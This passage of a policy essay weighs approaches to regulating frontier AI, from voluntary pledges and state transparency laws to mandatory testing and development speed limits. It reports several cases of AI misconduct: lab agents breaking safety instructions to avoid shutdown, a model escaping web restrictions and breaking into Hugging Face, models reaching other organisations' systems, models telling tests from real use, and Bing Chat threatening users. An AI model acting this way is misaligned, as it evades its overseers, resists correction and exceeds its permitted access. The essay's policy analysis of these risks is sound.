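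AI Futures Project finds this distinction incoherent, because forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasts put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16%, and another quarter put it above 40%. The group also points to early March 2020, when some people extrapolated from the spread of COVID-19 in Wuhan and others thought that predicting a global pandemic still required too many unproven assumptions. It argues that great uncertainty does not justify acting as if safety were certain.

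That seems right, but COVID-19 is a convenient example. AI Futures Project itself mentions the Halley's Comet scare of 1910, which came to nothing. The number of false alarms a government should accept for each real one depends on what the precautions cost, so COVID-19 alone cannot justify an expensive rule. Narayanan and Kapoor want early warning systems and more research on speculative risks, so they are not telling officials to ignore those risks.

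The main question is how capable AI will become. AI Futures Project wrote that models would enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years, and it doubts that defences built for ordinary criminals would hold against the resulting models. If models stay closer to human ability, resilience looks much more promising. Tests of current models can shift estimates of future capability, but they can't show where progress will stop.

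### Who holds the evidence

Many politicians and researchers would rather regulate on evidence than argue about forecasts. When Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors took a more careful position that year in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They asked for a high standard of evidence where a policy is "highly committal", which leaves room for lighter measures based on weaker evidence.

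There is a good case for requiring evidence of risk before legislating. A legislature that acts on a guess may regulate the wrong thing, and the previous section showed how much harm a mistaken rule does if nobody repeals it. Requiring evidence also protects people from restrictions based only on a belief they could reasonably reject.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is biased. Developers choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Researchers can spot a model that insults a group more easily than one that subtly associates the group with worse jobs. A good record can mislead too. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful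 missions before breaking apart on its tenth.

Some evidence of risk is never created. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use an engineer's worried email in court. A company that follows this advice has a reason not to investigate a risk too closely, or at least not to record what it finds. If a government then refuses to act without evidence, the company benefits from having produced none. This is probably their best argument, because it does not depend on anyone lying.

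Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. Process rules produce missing information about AI, so ignorance is a reason to adopt them now, even though it may be a reason to postpone substantive rules. Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments and incident reports. By their count, the United States had fully adopted only one of these, a government institute to study AI, by February 2025.

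Casper and colleagues are a little too relaxed about the burden of process rules. They call the risk of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's account of wasted compliance effort at Anthropic. A duty to test also requires someone to decide what to test for while still lacking some of the knowledge that testing is supposed to provide. Critics also worry that process rules lead to heavier ones. Casper and colleagues answer that if this happens, it will be because the information the rules produced persuaded people, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information. That is fair as long as legislators read the reports before they add to the rules.

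More testing will not always produce clear evidence, either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which test results before release do not reliably predict what a model will do in the world. Models also now distinguish tests from real use more often than they did. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it used to be, but a test that reveals a dangerous ability is still good evidence that the model has it.

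The evidence dilemma reappears in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), released in July. The panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who was not bound by that restriction, told governments "do not wait" at the launch, according to UN News (2026).

Requiring strong evidence of risk protects people from bad rules when those rules are costly and hard to undo. When the same requirement is applied to a duty to disclose or report, it mostly keeps people from learning about the risks, and the companies that hold the evidence have the least reason to share it. A sensible government would require much stronger evidence before blocking a product than before asking its maker what it knows.

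### Why Amodei changed his mind

Dario Amodei's position has moved roughly along these lines. By his account, Anthropic already believed in 2023 and 2024 that AI might one day escape human control or help people make biological weapons. But it did not know what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so rules written then would probably have missed the most important sources of risk. Amodei wrote two public letters about SB 1047 and says he has mixed feelings about the bill.

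Anthropic supported the California and New York laws of 2025, and a similar bill in Illinois in early 2026, because disclosure seemed the better first step. By June, after Claude Mythos Preview appeared, Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules, including mandatory outside tests.

Amodei's account of 2023 is only partly convincing. Anderljung and colleagues had already named cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control that year, three of the four areas where Amodei now wants mandatory tests. The fourth is AI that automates research and so speeds up the other risks. Legislators could therefore have identified most of the right risks in 2023, but they would have had much more trouble specifying the tests. Mythos Preview did so well on most of Anthropic's existing security tests that the company had to set it new tasks, and tests written into law in 2023 would now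 measure very little. This counts against detailed early rules, but a general duty to test for dangerous cyber abilities by the best current methods would not have become outdated.

It is also unclear how much the disclosure laws contributed. The evidence Amodei cites came from Anthropic's own tests, which the company chose to publish. His experience shows that evidence can change a position, but it gives less reason to think that disclosure laws will bring out evidence a company would rather withhold.

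### What Claude Mythos Preview did

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how they tested it in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They placed a program and its source code on an isolated system with no internet access, asked the model to find a security vulnerability, and left it to work. The model read the code, guessed at possible flaws, ran the program to check them, and wrote up anything it found with a demonstration. Another copy of the model then filtered out the trivial findings.

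Mythos Preview found flaws unknown to the software's makers in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years and would have let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search that found it took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

Automated tools had been finding flaws for years, so the greater change was in Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits, which are code that uses a flaw to attack a system. Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 had turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to look overnight for ways to run their own code on a remote machine, and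 found a complete, working exploit the next morning.

The model did not always succeed. It found a flaw in one program that keeps cloud customers' systems separate, but could not build a working exploit. Even so, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls the model's ability to develop exploits a step-change, and says this was one of the main reasons Anthropic held back a general release. Anthropic first gave the model to selected companies and open-source developers, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software.

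This supports the 2023 forecast in one respect. Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to write exploits, and the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Only a month earlier, the company had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. But Anthropic detected the ability before a general release and acted on it without a law requiring it to. Opponents of binding rules can point to this as a success for voluntary caution. Supporters can reply that the next company to build such a model may be less careful.

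Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience is also fairly strong. They point out that automated flaw-finding tools, which once seemed likely to help attackers, became standard equipment for defenders. Carlini and colleagues use the same precedent and also expect defenders to gain more in the long run. Anthropic makes that hope part of the case for Project Glasswing. The difficulty is the period before defenders gain that advantage. When Carlini and colleagues published their results, developers had fixed less than 1% of the flaws that the model had found. Even a few months' delay before similar models become widely available would greatly help people with thousands of repairs to make.

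### Biological weapons and loss of control

Amodei treats the cyber risks already found as the first of several dangers. He believes that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI may come not long after. These are again forecasts, and the evidence for them differs in kind from the cyber findings.

Mythos Preview provides little direct evidence about biological weapons. A model that looks for software flaws can run the program, see at once whether it crashes, and try again with little effort. Someone making a weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and can't check each step so easily. But Mythos Preview does show that a dangerous ability can emerge from broad improvements, which makes it harder to dismiss the same possibility in biology.

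The direct evidence on biology is mostly about risks that developers cannot rule out. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published two months before Mythos Preview, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not exclude the possibility that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It remained difficult to assess how far practical obstacles would still stop those novices. Amodei adds that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology and that a catastrophe could be much worse. If so, acting on weaker evidence there than in cybersecurity would be reasonable, but a government should say openly that it is doing so.

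Evidence about loss of control has to cover both what a model can do and whether it acts against instructions. Mythos Preview's exploits are evidence only of ability, because people had asked for them. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. The UN panel sounded more worried in July, when it reported growing evidence that AI agents (systems that plan and act towards goals with little supervision) already violate instructions. In laboratory settings, some had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

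The panel also found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. Its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said in the United Nations announcement (2026) that scientists cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Few technologies come with such a guarantee, so its absence is weaker evidence than a demonstrated danger. The cases of disobedience matter more, and they become more serious as the systems gain abilities like those of Mythos Preview.

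The evidence by mid-2026 was strongest for cyber risk, where researchers had demonstrated the dangerous ability itself. For loss of control, they had seen worrying behaviour but could not say how far it would go. For biological weapons, they relied heavily on being unable to rule out the danger. This evidence is enough to justify mandatory tests in all three areas. Any decision to block a particular model on biological grounds should depend on that model's test results, because the general evidence is not enough to justify it.

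### When the people warning of danger also sell the product

Many people distrust this evidence because it comes from Anthropic, which built Mythos Preview, designed the tests, chose which results to publish and sells AI models to the public. A warning that a model is dangerously powerful also advertises its power, and strict rules might burden Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic (a later section examines this). Amodei rejects the common industry view that AI merely needs better marketing, and says people worry because they correctly see that the risks are real. His statement doesn't establish that he is sincere, since an executive who had found that alarm sells would say the same thing.

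It is more useful to ask which findings other people can check. A software flaw is unusually good evidence in this respect because it exists regardless of what anyone thinks of Anthropic. OpenBSD's developers have fixed the 27-year-old flaw, and anyone who knows the code can examine it. Carlini and colleagues could not responsibly give details of flaws that were still unrepaired, and they acknowledged that this made some of their statements hard to verify. They instead published cryptographic fingerprints of the withheld documents, so that readers can later confirm that Anthropic already had them in April. No comparable check exists for a company's private judgment that a model might help someone make a biological weapon.

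The objection also applies to the other side. Companies that want no rules sell AI products too, and investors in AI have called for more evidence before new regulation. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* had 17 authors, and Casper and colleagues found that five had ties to for-profit companies that the original article did not list. A later note said that several authors had unlisted affiliations and were giving their personal views. Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more research before acting to the tobacco industry's use of scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. The comparison is a fair reason to be wary of motives, but it doesn't show that any particular call for evidence is mistaken.

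Almost everyone who has seen a frontier model before its release has an interest in the outcome, so rejecting evidence from interested parties would leave very little pre-release evidence. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to have outsiders repeat its tests, with enough access to find results the company would not have chosen to publish, but it does little to justify leaving the testing to Anthropic and then disregarding its reports.

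## Choosing the kind of standard

The standards a government could set for AI developers range from the lightest, promises of good behavior that nobody can enforce, to the heaviest, under which a public agency decides how soon a company may use its newest model to help build the next one. A duty to let outsiders test a model falls between these. Heavier standards can prevent more harm, but they require officials to know more, and they do more damage when those officials are wrong.

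### Voluntary pledges

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's new name for AI in general.) Mascellino describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release, and should stop them from breaking into other systems. An internal team then checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. The team and the auditor report to an independent committee of the company's board, which has to make sure that staff fix any problems. The directors would therefore be the first people to read a bad audit, and might be the only people who do.

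A company that ignores the accord faces no legal penalty, although Trump called it morally binding. The accord also adds little that is new. The signatories already followed several of its practices, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), and these had not always worked. For example, an OpenAI model bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the web and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The accord leaves room for later laws, but the people involved interpret it differently. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

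The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The developers' firmest promise is to build ways of shutting down models under their control, even during training and internal use. Their promise on outside testing is much weaker. They will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, which almost any company could say it already does. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that it is too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

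Pledges have the advantage that companies can agree on one in weeks and easily drop it if it proves to be a mistake. Good practices may also spread without any law, a process Amodei calls a "race to the top". When Anthropic hires someone who was attracted by one of its safety practices, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few of these messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

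This is a plausible mechanism, but Amodei admits that it works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the trade is a poor one because even the best current practice is "woefully inadequate". The more ordinary weakness is that a pledge binds only those who sign it, and only for as long as they find it affordable. (A later section looks at whether companies keep their pledges.)

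### Transparency duties

California's SB 53 turns some of these promises into law. It puts most of its duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (full text in AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come about in one of several listed ways, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

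The framework must cover ten topics, including the security of model weights, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using models internally. The developer also publishes a summary of its risk assessments and their results with each new frontier model. It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

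SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, rather than setting a level of safety that its models must reach. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its framework, fails to publish or report what the law requires, or makes a false statement, according to Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation* (2025). This makes a company's promises enforceable, but also gives it a reason to promise little. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

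SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a company apparently would not have to report the theft of a frontier model until somebody was hurt. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, and it is doubtful that the law would have required it to.

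New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same template. Governor Hochul signed the New York law in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble California's. The law creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois followed in July 2026.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
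| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

The Illinois deadline comes from the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), and the penalties and dates come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

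The three laws differ mainly in whether they require an audit. In California and New York, the state learns mostly what the company decides to write down. Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor can catch a company that breaks its promises, but could still give a clean report to a company that kept every promise in a weak framework.

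The case for transparency duties is that they are cheap and produce information that is useful whichever view of AI turns out to be right. They also protect employees who report dangers, and those employees may be a better source than official summaries. When these duties fail, it is usually because nobody acts on the documents companies file. California's office will publish a yearly report on incidents from January 2027, but the details will be anonymised and combined. The act does not give the office or the attorney general the power to stop a model's release because a report is alarming.

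### A general duty of care

A legislature could instead require developers to take reasonable care to prevent serious harm, and leave them to work out how. American tort law, which lets injured people sue whoever wronged them, already imposes a similar duty on most businesses. SB 1047 would have written that duty into statute for frontier developers.

A court judges whether a company was careful only after an accident. It compares what the company did with what a sensible company would have done, and orders it to pay damages if it fell short. Courts can require more care than is usual in an industry, and legislators don't have to foresee which precautions will be needed. In 1928 a storm off the American coast sank two barges whose tugboats had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in 1932 a federal appeals court still held the owners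 of these tugs liable, in *The T.J. Hooper*.

The same case shows the weakness, since the ruling came four years after the storm. In that time, a frontier developer might go through several generations of models without knowing what the law requires. If the harm is very large, the company may also be unable to pay. Amodei wants to keep existing liability and add regulation. Under his November proposal, which Mowshowitz quotes and supports on this point, a company that had complied with AI legislation could still be liable for failing to take reasonable care.

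The European Union uses a middle form that combines broad legal duties with a voluntary code. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, secure their models and report serious incidents. These duties are about as broad as a duty of care, so in July 2025 the EU also published a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, written by independent experts, that explains how to meet them. A company can sign the code and use it to show that it complies with the Act, or show this another way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

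A signatory writes a safety framework, as in California, but it must also decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before release. The code normally calls for independent evaluators to test the model as well. Its incident rules are stricter than California's in one important respect, because a developer has five days to report a serious security breach, including the theft of model weights, whether or not anyone is injured.

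The EU's penalties are also much larger than California's. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. But a code that companies help to shape can still gradually come to match what they already do. The AI Office also has to read long technical reports well enough to notice what is missing.

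### Broad principles or detailed rules

A duty of care is a principle, and the EU code combines a principle with some rules. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches. A principle might require developers to make their systems safe and secure, while a rule might require them to evaluate each system for dangerous capabilities using a particular published protocol.

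Companies know what a rule requires of them, and officials can enforce it cheaply because they only have to check whether companies followed it. But rules go out of date, and a company can follow every one of them without making anything safer. Principles last longer and let developers find better methods. But they cost more to enforce because someone has to judge each company's methods, and an honest company may not know whether it has done enough.

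Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles, closely supervising how developers apply them, and urgently building regulators' expertise. As officials learn which practices work, they can turn those practices into rules. The argument mainly assumes that people understand the risks poorly, that safety methods are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve those methods. These assumptions look reasonable for 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview became too capable for most of Anthropic's own security tests.

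The second and third parts of the advice are the difficult ones. A broad principle enforced by an agency with no technical staff is hardly more than a voluntary pledge, and governments find it easier to pass a principle than to hire people whom AI companies would pay far more. Some duties can also start as rules. Officials don't need to understand neural networks to set a deadline for reporting an incident, and a vague duty to report "promptly" would mostly help companies that don't want to report.

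### Outside testing and the power to block

Amodei's proposal of June 2026 is based on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which must approve the design of a new type of aircraft before an airline can carry passengers in it. Under the proposal, a qualified third party would test each of the most powerful models for dangers in cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to protect their model weights and promptly report incidents in these four areas.

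The details are less settled than the comparison suggests. The essay calls for outsiders to test the model itself. Amodei's company, Anthropic, published a legislative framework alongside the essay, and the framework's summary calls for developers to engage an independent evaluator to review their own evaluations and risk reports. This review is a much weaker check, since someone who only reads the company's results may miss a danger the company didn't look for. The framework is firmer about breaches and proposes civil penalties that are tied to global annual revenue and rise with repeated violations.

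This kind of standard can prevent a harm instead of punishing or documenting it, and it takes the final decision away from the company that profits from the release. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project), Lifland (2026) expects contested judgment calls about blocking because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still supports the power to block because he thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

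Aviation also shows how the arrangement can fail. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and congressional investigators faulted the FAA for delegating too much of the safety review to Boeing employees. An AI regulator would start with less expertise than the FAA had, and its tests would be less reliable. It could approve a dangerous model, and the approval might make customers less careful.

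The government could also block a safe product for bad reasons. Amodei wants the power confined to the four listed risks, with protection against political favouritism. His own company, Anthropic, could need that protection, because his proposal would let the government block its products and many of the president's supporters dislike him; Basu describes him as a "MAGA bogeyman". Requiring the government to publish its reasons and allowing a quick appeal to a court would help, though the court would need technical advice too.

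### Licensed private overseers

Governments could hire private organisations to supply the expertise they lack. Amodei's June essay allows for this through evaluators that the government authorises and inspects, an approach it calls "regulatory markets".

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government body would license private overseers, each with its own safety and security standards. A developer could choose an overseer, submit to its audits and receive a certificate. In return, people could no longer sue the developer in tort for harm that customers caused by misusing its models. The developer would lose this protection if it broke its overseer's standards, and the government could revoke the licence of an overseer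 that neglected its work.

Private bodies are attractive because they can pay technical staff properly and update their standards quickly. Developers would also have a reason to join voluntarily, because nobody knows how courts will divide the blame when a customer misuses a model. A company facing thousands of possible lawsuits may accept a good deal of auditing in exchange for predictable rules.

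The main objection is that developers would choose the people who judge them. An overseer that denies certification to too many clients will lose them to a more lenient competitor. Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage securities and many of those with top ratings turned out to be bad. Ball answers that the government can revoke an overseer's licence. But officials would first have to recognise that the overseer had become lax, which takes some of the expertise they were trying to hire. The liability protection makes a mistake worse, because the victims of a badly certified model would lose their claim against its developer.

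The bargain also depends on how much a developer must do to earn protection. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, offered protection even from liability for catastrophic harm if the developer had not caused it intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Ball asks for an audit, but a company that can get the same protection by publishing documents has little reason to accept anything stricter.

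### Speed limits

By September 2026 Amodei thought that testing each model was not enough, because the models were improving too quickly for safety work to keep up. His November proposal has five principles, which Lifland quotes at length:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test and audit the models, and the government can block training and internal use as well as release.
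3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A company waits before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
5. The government blocks the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The fourth principle addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. Companies have used models for small parts of this work for years. Amodei says a model may soon be able to build its successor without any human understanding the process, and that this would be dangerous. The wait is meant to draw a line between these two extremes. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially.

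Because the wait is fixed, it has little effect when progress is slow and more when progress is fast, which is the situation it is designed for. Suppose a company produces a much stronger model every 180 days. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, its researchers would have to work with the previous model for between a third and a half of the time. If the company began producing one every 60 days, they would always be at least one model behind.

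During Anthropic's own 14-day wait, staff can still use the new model for safety and security work, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Parekh adds that Amodei describes the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) interprets the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of the pressure on AI companies from investors and competitors. The gap is also the best argument for requiring the wait by law, because a company that waits alone falls behind those that don't.

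Lifland has estimated how much time these measures would gain. The figures are medians from AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, and Lifland says the uncertainty is high.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

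The six-week postponement of training, by contrast, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, and so does most of the progress.

Even the estimate for the longer wait is generous, because Lifland assumes the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Amodei would apply it only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could avoid the wait by making many small upgrades, or by describing capabilities research as safety research, since the two often overlap. Outsiders can't see which model a company's researchers are using. The fourth principle therefore depends heavily on the third, because evaluators inside the company would have some chance of noticing these evasions.

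A speed limit that is too strict delays useful products and gives a company that cheats an advantage over honest competitors. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator adjusts its cap as it learns, so a power to shorten the wait would be worth adding to Amodei's power to lengthen it. The model's cap applies to capability itself, so it resembles the fifth principle more than the fourth. The fifth principle is the hardest of the five to apply, because an agency would have to decide how much extra safety matches a given increase in capability, and nobody has a good measure of either.

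### The objection that all of this is too weak

Some people think the world needs to restrict AI development itself, and that none of these standards does so in time. They want governments to agree not to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until someone knows how to do it safely. They accept that this would be costly for industry and financial markets, but they consider a race to build superintelligence more dangerous.

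Part of their objection is about timing. Pledges and transparency duties let development continue while people write about the risks, and a duty of care takes effect mainly through lawsuits after someone has been hurt. Tests happen only once a model exists that could be stolen or used internally. Amodei's November principles partly address this by covering training and internal use, but companies would still keep moving towards the systems the objectors fear.

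The other part is about what the standards control. Lifland doubts that officials can control the pace of AI development well by judging whether each model's safety matches its capabilities, since no one yet knows how to judge this. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. An inspector can count chips more easily than judge whether an unfamiliar model is safe. But a cap would restrict useful research as well as dangerous research, since both run on the same chips.

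Lifland would go further and pause AI research as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei, who rejects a pause, thinks careful choices can make the risks very small.

Their disagreement is largely about how long it would take to learn to build very capable AI safely. If it takes a year or two, a few extra months would cover a useful share of that time. Lifland expects it to take many years, in which case a few months would help very little and no country could slow down alone for long enough. Neither can prove his estimate. Amodei has left room to change his mind, writing in his June essay that the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, and that governments may then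 need more aggressive measures.

The objection is persuasive as a warning against treating a disclosure law or a 90-day wait as a solution, but less so as a reason to oppose them. Countries that agreed to slow down would need inspectors who understand AI companies and a way to learn about incidents, and ordinary conduct standards are one way to develop both. But these standards could also make legislators feel that they have already dealt with the problem. This political risk is real but hard to measure.

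### The five kinds compared

| Kind of standard | What the developer must do | Who checks | What follows a breach | Best argument for it | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | Keep its promises on controls, audits and shutdown | The company and auditors it appoints | Criticism | Quick to agree and easy to change | Companies drop it when it becomes costly |
| Transparency duty | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | State officials; outside auditors in Illinois | Fines of up to $1 million or $3 million | Cheap, and informs later rules | Vague promises that nobody acts on |
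| Duty of care | Take reasonable care to prevent serious harm | Courts, after the harm; the AI Office under the EU's middle form | Damages; in the EU, fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Covers dangers that nobody listed | Unclear until a court or regulator decides |
| Outside testing with power to block | Submit models to qualified testers before release | A public agency or licensed private evaluators | A blocked release; penalties tied to revenue | Can stop a harm before it happens | Unreliable tests, or a regulator that depends on the company |
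| Speed limit | Wait before using a much stronger model to build the next | A public agency and evaluators inside the company | Not yet settled; the wider proposal includes a power to block training and release | Gives safety work time to catch up | Companies relabel research or split upgrades |

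## Deciding which developers are covered

Even a light requirement can overreach if it applies to the wrong AI developers. A 90-day wait might suit a few companies whose models can nearly build their own successors, but it would achieve nothing at a university whose best model is two years behind. Legislators have to decide whom to cover before they know which models will be dangerous, and they usually do so with a numerical threshold. Risk doesn't jump at any particular number, so every threshold covers some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones.

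Lobbyists also bargain over scope. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), legislators answered objections to SB 53 partly by narrowing it. They raised the revenue at which the heavier duties begin from $100 million to $500 million and entirely excluded models below the compute threshold.

A law can cover developers based on the models they train, the size of the company, or what people use the models for.

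### Counting a model's computation

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Laws measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *General FAQ*). California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26, and Illinois copied them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

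Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text it learned from can estimate the total. For each token (a word or piece of a word), training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct it. So

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

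The model passes the EU threshold about a tenth of the way through its training and finishes just under the American one. Another 5% of training would bring it to 1.008 × 10^26 operations, and the state laws would apply. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, uses the same method to estimate that training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

The extra 5% could come from later training instead of more text. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) includes the compute used for any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer adds later. Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) reports that industry observers think this later training takes 10 to 20% of a model's total compute. At 10%, the example model would total about 1.07 × 10^26 operations.

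Other cases are harder to settle. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the computation another model used to write its training data, or the work it repeated after a training run crashed. Two states with the same computation threshold could answer differently, and a company near the threshold has reason to prefer the answer that keeps it below. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on the subject in 2023, compare this to American banking, where people split up large transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold.

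Computation still has advantages as a trigger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts whom Governor Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047, points out that a developer can estimate computation before training begins, but can test for dangerous abilities only once it has a model. A trigger based on test results would also reward companies for not testing. But outsiders can't easily check the computation figure unless they can monitor the data centre. When Epoch AI has to infer a model's computation from its test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which could easily put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

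### Why a fixed number ages

As chips get cheaper and companies spend more, a fixed threshold eventually covers ordinary models as well as the exceptional ones legislators meant it for. At the same time, it starts to miss models that are just as capable, because developers find ways to get the same abilities from less training.

One way is to spend more computation when people use the model. In September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released o1, which does better on many tasks when it has longer to work on a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although Epoch AI thinks its training probably fell below even the EU's threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the existing thresholds all count training computation but not computation spent in use. This omission matters more each year, as capacity to run AI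 agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, against 2.6-fold for computing capacity in general (Epoch AI's *Data Insights*).

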